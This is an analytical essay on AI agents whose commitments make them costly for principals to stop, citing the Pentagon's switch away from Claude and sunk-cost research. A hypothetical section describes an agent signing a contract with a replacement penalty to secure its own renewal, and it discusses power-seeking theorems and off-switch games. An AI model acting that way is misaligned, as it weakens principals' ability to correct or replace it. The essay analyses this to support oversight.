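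A source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on the military's networks, told Scientific American that installing another model was simple. Replacing what people had built around Claude took longer. Palantir's Maven system, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, relied on instructions and workflows that its makers had created with Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir had to rebuild some of its software. Developers stood to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Some staff went back to answering questions by hand in Excel.

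Users also had to learn a new model's faults. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who is now at Georgetown University, worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The most skilled users had the most to lose because they had built the most elaborate workflows.

Air Force Times reports that some staff delayed the change because they were still building workflows with Claude, and that a chief information officer at another agency planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement. Officials and contractors also had to choose between moving fully to a rival and keeping the ability to return quickly. That ability is useful if the dispute might end, but it means maintaining two systems or only partly adopting the new one.

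*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on August 27 a federal judge blocked the wider campaign against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to choose a different vendor. On September 25, in a separate case, an appeals court upheld the military's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. By then, anyone at the Pentagon who had waited for a settlement had run out of time.

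On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the work on Maven had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael called relying on one model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. By October 5 the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026). That was about seven months after the removal order and a month after the deadline. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), which relays the BBC's report, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

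Replacement therefore took longer than the government had ordered but much less time than the longest estimates had predicted. People who like a tool and expect to lose it may exaggerate how hard it is to replace. The alternatives also improved during those months. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. F can rise while an agent works, and it may rise quickly in a field where the best model changes every few months.

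Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a strong incentive to call the result a success. Another official, who paid for Claude privately, told Vincent that 20 minutes with it at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. That comparison isn't fair to the new models either, because the official blamed the military's unclassified platform, which didn't let users build agents or connect the AI to their email.

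An ordinary company would probably find it harder to replace an agent than this case suggests. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and few customers could expect that sort of attention. Kahn also described Claude's role there as closer to a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. Claude summarized information but didn't hire staff or deal with suppliers. An agent that had done those things for a year would leave its successor more to learn.

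The episode also differed from an ordinary check-in because Hegseth decided that Claude had to go and accepted the drawbacks of replacing it. It is therefore weak evidence of whether a manager weighing the drawbacks against the benefits would have switched. The Pentagon also replaced Claude with AI from several other vendors, which reduced its dependence on Anthropic but not on AI.

### When leaving gets easier

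Other customers seem to be spreading their risk too. A chart published with Messer's article shows the share of large companies running at least three families of AI models rising from 68 to 81 percent. This is limited evidence that they are free to leave a vendor, because a company might use one vendor's model to write code, another's to answer customers and a third's to summarize meetings, and be unable to replace any of them quickly. Its freedom to leave depends on whether a second model could take over the same task, with access to the same data and approval to use it.

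AI can also do much of the work of switching. In *AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in*, Sobrado (2026) argues that changing software vendors used to be so painful that vendors could get away with being lazy, and that customers can now bargain harder because AI handles the tedious parts. This seems most plausible for converting files and rewriting code, where a company can check the result against the old system. AI would have shortened the move away from Oracle. It helps less with security approvals or with a supplier who has dealt only with the old agent.

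Some large customers are already renegotiating their annual contracts with AI developers, at a point when software sellers traditionally push for a bigger commitment (Palazzolo, *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting*). A customer that can credibly threaten to leave is in a stronger position than the printing press owner. But large customers have the most bargaining power, and a small business with one agent and no technical staff may have very little.

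All of this makes it easier to change vendors, but some of it also makes a company more dependent on automation. A company with three AI vendors and no human buyers can switch when one vendor raises prices or one model performs badly. Switching helps little when all three models share a problem, for example if each would pay the same forged invoice. The company would then need somebody who knows how purchasing works, and it may have stopped employing such people because changing vendors had become so easy.

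## Escalation of commitment in the people who renew

In the cases described so far, principals renewed the agent's mandate because stopping would have left them worse off. People also renew when they would be better off stopping. Researchers call this *escalation of commitment*, which means investing more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested in it.

A single renewal of this kind can have lasting effects, because the agent keeps making commitments afterwards. In the four-payment project described earlier, the renewal threshold in March was 65. Suppose the forecast that month had been 60 instead of 70. Continuing would have been worth −15 and stopping −10, so the company should have stopped. If the manager had renewed anyway, to avoid wasting the first 25, the agent would have spent another 25 and signed more contracts by June. The threshold would then be 30,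 so the same forecast of 60 would justify continuing, and the June decision would look sound to anyone who reviewed it alone.

### The losing division

The organizational psychologist Barry Staw published the best-known experiment on escalation in his 1976 paper "Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy". He asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Half of them chose one of two divisions to receive $10 million for research. The other half read that a predecessor had made that choice. All of them then saw five more years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or got worse. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that students gave to the division chosen first.

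| Who made the first choice | Division recovered | Division got worse |
|---|---|---|
| The student | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| A predecessor | 8.4 | 9.4 |

Giving money to a struggling division isn't necessarily a mistake, since it may need the money more. The evidence of bias is the gap between 13.1 and 9.4, because both groups saw the same kind of bad results. Staw attributed the gap to self-justification, in which people who feel responsible for a loss invest more in the hope of proving they were right all along.

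Other researchers have had trouble replicating this result. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, repeated the condition in which people had chosen the losing division themselves, and found no escalation. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's case to 365 Polish speakers, a sample about 50 percent larger than his. Participants gave more money to a product that was doing well, and it made no difference who had chosen it. This result isn't conclusive either, because the experiment had no attention checks and left out a step in which Staw's students wrote down their reasons for the first choice.

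The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's register of replications adds a mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. Responsibility probably matters for some people in some settings, but the effect is too unreliable to predict what a particular manager will do at a check-in.

### Theatre tickets and a plane

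Arkes and Blumer tested whether past spending affects real behaviour. The first 60 people who came to buy a $15 season ticket at Ohio University's theatre were randomly charged $15, $13 or $8. After that, they all had the same plays to choose from and nothing more to pay. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups didn't differ significantly. The random pricing makes this a good design, but only 54 people provided usable data, and the early difference was only just significant by a lenient statistical test.

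Their questionnaires produced much larger differences. In one, students imagined running an airline that had spent $10 million on a plane that radar couldn't detect. With the project 90 percent complete, another firm started selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last of the research budget to finish. Other students read about the same competitor, but their company hadn't started work on its own plane, and only 10 of 60 would have spent $1 million on it.

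Part of that gap may come from the attraction of finishing things, discussed earlier. Students may also have assumed that a plane on which $10 million had been spent would be better than one built for $1 million. Arkes and Blumer tried to rule this out by raising the price of the new plane to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes. But the change also made the remaining cost ten times as high, so the result doesn't rule out that assumption.

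Past spending can also distort the forecast. In another version of the plane story, students who had already invested put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 percent on average, compared with 34 percent among those who hadn't. Schultze (2012) found that people responsible for starting a course of action judged later information in a way that favoured reinvesting, and that this partly explained why they escalated. A manager can therefore follow the renewal rule exactly and still renew too often, because the bias is already in B.

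Knowing about sunk costs doesn't seem to help people much. Arkes and Blumer gave another of their questions, about two ski trips booked for the same weekend, to economics students who had studied sunk costs that term. About a third chose the more expensive trip over the one they expected to enjoy more, and the share was similar among psychology students who had never taken economics.

In 2012 Dustin Sleesman, Donald Conlon and colleagues combined several decades of such studies in a meta-analysis. People tended to escalate more when they had already invested more, when they were responsible for the first decision, when failure threatened their self-image and when the project was near completion. A meta-analysis gives a better overall picture than any one experiment, but its results can still be distorted by weaknesses in the studies it combines and by journals' tendency to publish positive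 results.

Most of these studies also ask people to imagine a situation. Meyer (2012) points out in *Early termination of failing projects* that the typical experiment is a short description of a simple project at one point in time. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* describes the evidence from actual behaviour as limited and inconsistent. Negrini and colleagues found that the same people honoured sunk costs in hypothetical stories but did the reverse when they made real investment choices. Managers with a budget to protect may therefore not be as stubborn as students who were asked about an imaginary plane.

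### When someone else did the spending

The agent has usually done the spending before a check-in. If people escalated only to defend their own decisions, a manager seeing the contracts for the first time might judge them with some detachment, as Staw's students did when they inherited a losing division.

But people are also influenced by costs that others have paid. Olivola (2018), in *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, found this across eight experiments with 6,076 participants. In one scenario, participants decided whether to keep eating a cake that they, a friend, an acquaintance from work or a stranger had bought. According to APS's *How Other People's Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy*, the effect appeared when someone else had paid, and how close that person was made no obvious difference. Arkes and Blumer had found something similar when they retold the plane story about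 a company called Acme. Of 58 students, 37 thought Acme should finish its plane, while only 2 of another group of 37 thought it should start one.

One explanation is that people hate waste, even of someone else's money or effort. *Evidence for an Interpersonal Sunk Cost Effect in the absence of Waste* tests this in four experiments with 1,481 participants, including stories in which the earlier effort could be used for a new goal and so would not be wasted. Another person's effort still made participants more likely to persist, and in one experiment it had more influence than their own. Respect for someone else's work may therefore be part of the explanation. It is an open question whether people extend that respect to a program's work, and a manager may feel less for an agent than for the three people it hired.

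A manager also becomes more responsible with each renewal. At the first check-in, the manager has at most chosen the agent and the task. By the fourth, the manager has read three reports and approved three renewals, perhaps in front of colleagues. If Staw was right about self-justification, it would then apply in full, even though the agent chose every supplier.

### How stopping looks to other people

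A manager may also renew because other people approve of renewing. *Essays on Judgment and Decision Making* (Umphres, 2020) reports experiments that Umphres ran with Charles Dorison and others, in which observers read about someone's decision and rated that person. One experiment used the plane story, with an invented chief executive. The table gives the average competence rating on a scale from 1 to 5.

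| Already spent | Executive invests | Executive declines |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.63 | 3.98 |
| $10 million | 4.08 | 3.46 |

The pattern was similar for a governor deciding whether to spend the final $4 billion on an infrastructure project that new technology had made much less useful. When the state had already spent $36 billion, observers rated the governor's competence at 3.62 for continuing and 3.11 for stopping.

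In another experiment, observers could share a 20-cent bonus with the person they had rated. In this one, the decision-maker had taken over after somebody else made the first investment, so observers couldn't be rewarding them for sticking to their own earlier choice. When money had already gone into the plane, observers gave 34 percent of the bonus to people who continued and 27 percent to people who stopped. When the experiment was repeated, the shares were 35 and 29 percent. The sums and differences are small, but an annual bonus or a promotion could depend on the same judgments.

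Further experiments by Umphres found that third parties placed 29 percent more trust in people who escalated than in people who didn't, and that those who escalated were in fact 15 percent more trustworthy. Even if sticking with a failing project is a bad financial decision, observers may be right to see it as a sign that someone keeps promises. But when observers reward escalation, a manager who fully understands sunk costs can still have a selfish reason to renew.

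### A world's fair and a nuclear plant

Large projects can come under several of these pressures in turn. Jerry Ross and Barry Staw studied two such projects, Expo 86 in Vancouver and the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, and described escalation as a sequence. A project begins because its forecasts look good. When the results disappoint, its backers defend it, first to themselves and then to others. Later, the organization around the project and the outsiders who rely on it make it hard to stop, whatever anyone thinks of it.

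When the government of British Columbia began planning Expo 86, a world's fair with a transport theme, in the late 1970s, it expected to lose about 6 million Canadian dollars. By 1985 the expected loss was more than 300 million. Early forecasts had shown ticket sales and other income covering most of the cost. The province's premier, Bill Bennett, had tied his reputation to the fair, so cancelling it as the estimates rose would have meant admitting a very public mistake. Eventually builders, hotels and foreign exhibitors had made plans around the opening date, and stopping would have hurt them as well as the government.

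The fair opened on time in 1986 and recorded about 22 million visits. Many people in Vancouver remember it as a success, and a government may reasonably accept a loss for tourism and civic pride. The rising deficit shows that the fair cost far more than the province had first agreed to, but not that cancelling it in 1985 would have been better.

Shoreham ended much worse. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the nuclear plant in the 1960s at an estimated cost of $75 million. It abandoned the plant in 1989, after spending more than $5 billion, without ever running it commercially. At first, nuclear power looked like a source of cheap electricity, and other utilities were building plants too. As delays and new safety rules raised the cost, executives who had championed Shoreham kept defending it. Local opposition grew after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and in 1983 Suffolk County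 refused to take part in an evacuation plan, saying that nobody could safely evacuate that part of Long Island.

By then the company's survival depended on the plant. A utility could hope to recover its spending through customers' bills if the plant ran, but abandoning it threatened a loss large enough to bankrupt the company. Money already spent normally doesn't count in the renewal rule, but here it did, because what the company could later charge depended on finishing. After two decades of bad news, the company gave up Shoreham only when New York State made stopping affordable by offering to take the plant for a token $1 and allow higher electricity rates.

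Of the pressures in Ross and Staw's sequence, those from outsiders and from the company's finances change the case for renewing most. A utility's bankruptcy is a real cost of quitting, while a premier's embarrassment mainly affects the premier. A manager who could ignore personal and political pressure would therefore have stopped early on, but later even a perfectly detached manager might have continued. Ross and Staw chose both cases because the projects escalated, so the cases can't show how often escalation happens or whether its stages usually come in that order.

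The order might well be different with an AI agent. Andon Labs' agents hired staff and opened supplier accounts within weeks. So the exit costs can be in place by the first check-in, before the manager has anything to defend.

### What makes people stop

The most common advice is to let somebody new decide. In 1997 Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput published a study of how 132 California banks handled bad loans over nine years. Banks with new senior managers set aside more money for losses and wrote off more bad loans. That fits the idea that newcomers have less to defend. But a new manager also has a reason to write off too much, since the loss counts against the predecessor and makes later years look better.

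Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested Staw and Ross's advice in a working organization and found conditional support for separating the first decision from later ones. Separation can fail if the new decision-maker identifies with the person who started the project. In three experiments, *Vicarious entrapment* found that second decision-makers invested more in a failing programme after taking the first decision-maker's perspective, or when the two depended on each other. A new reviewer who spends a week with the project's manager before deciding may therefore be less independent than expected. Handing the decision to a committee doesn't solve the problem by itself, because *Escalation Of Commitment In Groups And The Moderating Effects Of Information Framing* reports that groups also escalate when they are responsible for an earlier investment.

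A newcomer faces the same exit costs as everyone else. Long Island Lighting, for example, got a new chairman in 1984 but kept Shoreham for another five years.

Setting a limit in advance is another remedy. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw compared several ways to reduce escalation and found that it helped when people set a minimum result beforehand and agreed to change course if they missed it. It also helped to judge people on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out, and to make failure less threatening. Umphres suggests that the best methods may work because they make stopping less socially damaging. For example, a manager who agreed in January to stop if orders fell below 200 has less to explain when they do, because stopping keeps a promise.

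A limit on total spending can be a mistake, however. Chip Heath found in 1995 that people who set budgets sometimes turn down a further investment that is still worth making. Suppose a company decides in advance to spend no more than 75 on a project, and reaches that limit when it could pay another 25 to finish and receive a benefit of 60. If stopping is free and the fallback is worth nothing, obeying the limit forgoes a net gain of 35. A limit on the result avoids this because it concerns B, which the company can compare with what remains to be paid.

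Naming the alternative may also help. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale found in 1986 that people were less inclined to continue a losing project when the experimenters spelled out what else they could do with the money. F is easy to forget when a report describes only the project.

In 1979 Joel Brockner, Myril Shaw and Jeffrey Rubin found that people put less into a losing effort if they had to act to continue than if they had to act to stop. This favours a mandate that lapses unless the principal renews it. The advantage disappears if renewal becomes a monthly formality.

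### AI models in the same experiments

If people are poor judges of their own failing projects, a principal might ask an AI model to judge them instead. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) reports 6,500 trials with o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. When o4-mini worked alone on a version of Staw's case, it did the opposite of escalating and gave losing divisions less than those that had recovered. On average, it gave a losing division $4.7 million of the $20 million if it had chosen the division itself and $5.2 million if a predecessor had. Recovered divisions got about $14 million. Staw's students gave an average of $13.1 million to losing divisions they had chosen themselves.

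The results were much stranger when o4-mini advised a human executive. It never supported putting more money into a failing division, but it supported moving money out of one in only 12.6 percent of trials. When the division had recovered, o4-mini backed staying with it in 5.6 percent of trials and abandoning it in 85.8 percent. Working alone, the same model had favoured the successful division by more than two to one. Some of this may reflect how Barkett and colleagues worded the question or coded the answers, so the perfect score for rejecting escalation is weak evidence that the model resists it.

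Barkett and colleagues also had two AI agents discuss the losing division for three rounds. The agents escalated in 46.2 percent of trials when one made the decision and the other advised, and in 99.2 percent when the two were equals. If the 99.2 percent figure is right, it would be a serious warning against letting a team of agents review its own project.

There is reason to doubt this result because the reported figures are inconsistent. Barkett and colleagues report that one of the divisions received an average share of 0.487 of the money overall, but 0.462 and 0.992 in the two groups. The groups were almost the same size, so the overall average should be about 0.73. Barkett and colleagues also calculate that each group would have had about 68 cases of escalation if the arrangement had made no difference. That implies 136 cases in total, but the reported rates add up to 364. Since 136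 is the number of trials without escalation, the labels may have been swapped. If so, the equal partners almost never escalated.

In the last experiment, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over 20 years. The character's stock options depended on that division, and the character was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. o4-mini gave the division 69 percent of a $50 million budget on average, and at least 60 percent in nearly every trial. No version of the experiment left out these pressures for comparison. The stock options also gave the character a selfish reason to favour the division, so o4-mini may only have been playing the part well. Still, companies give their agents names, job titles and life stories, and it would be sensible to leave those out when asking a model whether a project should end.

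All of this concerns one fairly small model that is now well out of date. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, a later open-weight model from OpenAI, and found essentially no sunk-cost effect, regardless of which personality the prompt gave the model or whether the prompt named the effect. The comparable effect in people is about 35 percentage points. But the test was easy, because the stories stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective.

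Models may do worse when they have to notice this for themselves. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a game in which players fill fishing nets by accepting offers of different animals. A player who has half filled one net may do better to abandon it for another. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people. GPT-5 persisted more and on average filled fewer nets than people, although it chose equally well once it switched. Data from the human version were public, so some models may have been trained on them.

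Models seem to avoid the error in stories but sometimes make it in play, which is roughly the reverse of what Negrini and colleagues found in people. The experiments differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but a model's good answer to a textbook question is evidently a weak guide to how it will behave in the middle of a long task. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and the newest agents may play differently.

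Warning a model about bias may not prevent it. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on a set of judgment errors, including the sunk-cost fallacy. The errors moved the models' answers by 3 to 8 percentage points on average, and prompts meant to prevent them made the models slightly less accurate. These figures cover the whole set, so they don't show how much of the effect came from sunk costs.

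### Does AI advice help people stop?

*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), comes closer to what a principal would want to know. In August 2025, BIT, a research company that began as a unit of the British government, gave 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States a series of decisions, some with help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a volunteer had booked a hotel room for a club's annual meeting, and the local library then offered a better room for free. Half the participants read that the club had already paid the full $300, which it couldn't get back. The others read that it had paid a $30 deposit and would owe another $270 on the day.

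Without AI, having paid in full made people 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel. Among people who had to consult the AI before answering, the difference was 16 points. The AI had no clear effect when people could ignore it, or when they had to use it but it asked questions to make them reflect instead of recommending an answer.

The 29 points overstate the bias, because people who had paid only the deposit would save $270 by moving. R was higher for them, and they were right to respond to it. The fairer measure is the share who chose the hotel after paying in full, since the library was better and moving cost nothing. BIT estimates this share at about 52 percent without AI and 32 percent with it, which is still a useful improvement.

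Only 70 percent of the people who had to use the AI finished, compared with 94 percent of those without it. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more willing to take advice, and BIT calculates that under the worst assumptions the benefit could shrink greatly or even reverse. The advice also didn't teach people anything lasting. When they later decided, without AI, whether to see a film with terrible reviews, having already bought a ticket swayed them as much as it swayed people who had never had help. On a question about magazine subscriptions, the AI made a different bias worse.

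The library question contained everything needed to answer it, but at a check-in the adviser has to estimate B and R, often from a report the agent wrote. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) warns that someone could manipulate an agent's work history to steer the agent towards wrong answers. Even an honest history may make a project look more promising than it is, if it describes every setback as nearly solved.

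If the principal hides the history from the adviser, the adviser won't know that the last three cost estimates were too low. The principal can avoid this by splitting the job between two reviewers. The first, human or AI, uses the full record to estimate the expected benefit, remaining cost, exit cost and fallback value. The second sees only those four figures and recommends whether to renew. The second reviewer doesn't see the sunk costs, so it can't take them into account, but a first reviewer who wants the project to continue can still inflate the expected benefit.

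## Why an obedient agent would leave its principal bound

Biased managers help explain why companies renew failing projects, but how expensive stopping has become by then depends on what the agent did between check-ins. An agent may bind its principal because commitments help with the task, because its instructions give it no reason to count the cost of stopping, or because renewal would help it reach its goal. More than one of these reasons may apply to the same agent, but each would lead to different behaviour when renewal is in doubt.

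### Commitments are useful

A supplier that can count on three years of orders can afford to charge less than one that may lose the customer next month. Good staff want some security, and a partner won't spend money adapting its product for a company that may soon leave. An agent told to succeed will therefore sign long contracts and make firm offers, as a good manager would.

Giving up a choice can also win a better bargain, as the economist Thomas Schelling showed in a 1956 essay. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house and the seller would accept $16,000. If the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will lose $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, the seller can't hope to get more. In his 1991 book *Commitment*, Pankaj Ghemawat similarly argued that a company's lasting advantages come from choices that are hard to reverse, because rivals can quickly copy anything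 that is easy to do and undo.

An agent that never committed its principal to anything would be bad at its job, but a good agent also considers the chance that the principal will stop the project. Suppose a service costs $1,000 a month, and the supplier offers a discount for a one-year contract with no early exit. The principal will review the project after three months and has a 20 percent chance of stopping it. Paying monthly then costs $10,200 on average, which is $3,000 for the first three months plus an 80 percent chance of another $9,000. The one-year contract is cheaper only if it costs less than $850 a month, so the agent should want a discount of more than 15 percent. If the chance of stopping is 40 percent, the discount should be more than 30 percent. An agent that makes commitments only for the principal's benefit therefore becomes more cautious about them as renewal becomes less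 certain.

### A cost that nobody put in the instructions

An agent whose only instruction is to keep the monthly bill low would sign the one-year contract for a discount of 1 percent. This would save $10 a month, but if there is a 20 percent chance that the principal will stop, the contract would cost the principal $1,680 more on average than paying monthly. The principal loses money only if it later decides to stop, and the agent's objective doesn't include that decision.

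AI researchers call harm of this kind a *side effect*. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalize that. Turner also quotes an earlier warning, which applies to the 1 percent discount, that such an agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand".

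Real instructions can be just as brief. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Andon Labs told Luna, the agent at its San Francisco shop, to do whatever it wanted with the space and turn a profit. A careful reader would take "profit" to mean what is left after the cost of closing the shop. An agent that watches only the monthly accounts would miss that cost, which doesn't appear there until the shop closes.

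Speed makes the problem worse. A manager who makes four small commitments a month makes 12 between quarterly check-ins, while an agent that makes ten a day makes about 900. If each costs $200 to undo, too little to seem worth a meeting, and none has expired, the manager has added $2,400 to the exit cost and the agent has added $180,000.

### When renewal serves the goal

An agent can also have a reason to make itself expensive to dismiss. Suppose its goal is to maximize a shop's profits through December, and the principal will review its mandate at the end of June. The agent expects the shop to earn $5,000 a month if it stays and $4,000 a month under a successor, and it estimates a 60 percent chance of renewal. A $1,000 contract that does nothing for sales would raise that chance to 90 percent because it includes a penalty for replacing the agent. The agent signs because it expects the better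 chance of renewal to be worth $1,800 on average, which is $800 more than the contract costs.

To sign, the agent only has to care about profits after June and believe that it is better than its successor. If its goal covered only the profits up to June, it would have no reason to. It doesn't need a salary to protect, as Shleifer and Vishny's managers have, or any fear of shutdown. If it is wrong about its successor, and the successor would earn $6,000 a month, the principal loses the $1,000 and, on average, another $1,800 in profits.

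*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) argues that many different goals would give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. It studies *Markov decision processes*, simplified worlds in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or carry on and settle in any one of three other states. Across all the ways of assigning four different rewards to these four final states, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a quarter. In the rest, an agent that cares about long-run reward should carry on. The paper proves general versions of this result, in which most ways of assigning any set of rewards favour keeping options open.

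The theorems assume an agent that acts optimally in a finite world it can fully observe, though Turner's 2022 thesis extends them to many other decision procedures. A bigger difficulty is that developers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify a goal that gives the agent no bad incentive to seek power.

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that facts about shuffled goals are weak evidence of how an agent with one particular goal will behave. The count also depends on how the modeller represents shutdown. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, the agent would then prefer going to Dreamland under most goals. If that conclusion seems absurd, the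 original count is a poor guide to behaviour too.

Thorstad mainly disputes the much stronger claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even though money would help with many goals. This point is less reassuring about renewals, because even an agent without great ambition could prefer a contract that makes it slightly harder to replace. Still, counting possible goals can't show that today's agents have that preference.

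The theorems also concern the agent's own options. A three-year lease restricts the agent as well as the principal, so an agent that wanted to keep its options open would normally avoid one. It would prefer a contract that costs nothing unless the principal dismisses the agent. A series of such contracts would be better evidence that an agent was seeking renewal than any number of long leases.

### The off-switch game

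An agent may also have a good reason to let a human stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants whatever a human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the plan is worth 40 to the human and a 25 percent chance that it is worth −60. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 15 on average. If the human knows which value is correct and chooses sensibly, waiting is worth 30, because the human will stop the bad plan. With U for the value of the plan, the gain from waiting over the robot's next best choice is

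min{ Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }.

Here the two terms are 30 and 15, so the gain is 15. The gain is never negative when the human is rational, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

The robot gains less from waiting if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly a third of the time, waiting is worth 15, the same as acting at once. If the human errs more often than that, the robot does better to bypass the human. But only mistakes that stop a good plan make waiting worse than acting. A principal who renews too readily, as in the escalation studies, lets some bad plans through, but the robot would have carried those out anyway. A robot that is certain of its plan gains nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that needless uncertainty makes a robot less useful, so designers can't solve this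 by making it extremely uncertain.

In this game, stopping is worth 0 whatever the robot has done. But an agent with a mandate acts for months before the principal decides, and it can change what stopping is worth. If the robot first signs a contract that lowers the value of stopping from 0 to -60, the human loses 60 whether or not the bad plan goes ahead. The right to stop the plan is then worthless, even though the off switch still works, and the average outcome falls from 30 to 15. A robot that fully shared the human's interests would foresee this loss and sign only if the contract itself was worth more than 15, just as the good manager wants a large enough discount.

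The result depends on several other assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their game lasts one round and that the robot can learn what the human wants only from the off switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what the human wants and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's errors typically unrealistic, and works out what the robot should do under any other assumptions about them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human whose reasoning is sensible but limited.

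The most relevant extension for a check-in is *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), because its assistant knows things that the human doesn't. In one example, the assistant has code to delete some files and knows whether it was written for the old or the new version of the operating system, but only the human knows which version is running. Old-version code fails harmlessly on the new system, while new-version code crashes the old one. The assistant does best by running old-version code without asking and asking about new-version code. Its average payoff is then 1.75, compared with 1 if it always asks. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less, so a principal can't assume that a better-informed check-in will make the agent more willing to defer.

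According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Thornley proposes another approach, which doesn't rely on uncertainty. It is to build agents with incomplete preferences, so that they are neutral between futures in which they run for different lengths of time. Such an agent should not want to give anything up to be renewed, but it could still sign a one-year contract to get a 1 percent discount.

### Why following instructions is not enough

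An obedient agent stops when its principal tells it to, but by then it may have signed contracts that outlast its mandate. Obedience at the check-in can rule out open resistance, but long contracts remain just as useful to the agent, and it may still ignore the cost of stopping if its instructions don't mention it.

Literal obedience can make matters worse. *The Veto Variable* describes work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others in which an agent can do better by acting on what it infers a fallible human wants than by following the literal instruction. An agent asked to reduce the monthly bill might infer that its principal would also want to be able to leave the contract cheaply, and turn down the 1 percent discount. But it would need to know how much being able to leave is worth to the principal, and if it guessed too high, it would turn down good contracts.

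An agent's commitments help secure what the principal wants if the agent has the right goal, but they make a mistaken goal harder to correct. Suppose a company wants profitable customers but tells its agent to maximize sign-ups, and the agent attracts 2,000 customers by guaranteeing a low price for three years. After one year, the company discovers that it loses $20 a year on each of them. If the price were set monthly, the company could change the agent's goal and raise the price almost immediately. Under the guarantee, it faces another $80,000 in losses over the remaining two years, even if it corrects the goal that day.

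Turner describes setting a goal as a repeated process in which designers specify the goal, see what the agent does and correct the goal. The correction comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as breaking expensive factory equipment. A check-in is one round of this process, and it works only if the agent's earlier actions have left the principal able to pursue the corrected goal.

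Principals can still have good reason to use agents whose goals don't match their own perfectly. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that near-perfect agreement is necessary if an agent is to make every decision, but that delegating some kinds of decision can be sensible with much less, because the agent may know more than the principal or be able to do things the principal can't. The paper also notes that a capable agent may get into situations the principal would never have faced, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. Commitments extend this problem because they also change the decisions the principal later faces. For example, a company may be right to let an agent choose suppliers but wrong to let it choose the length of their contracts.

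### What agents have done

Mona, the agent that runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, signed a three-year electricity contract, according to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*. Daily Sabah reported in May 2026 that less than $5,000 of the original budget remained and that it was unclear how long the experiment would last. Mona may have ignored the chance that the café would close. But the reports don't give the price, the exit terms or the cost of a shorter contract, and a careful manager might have signed the same deal for a large enough discount.

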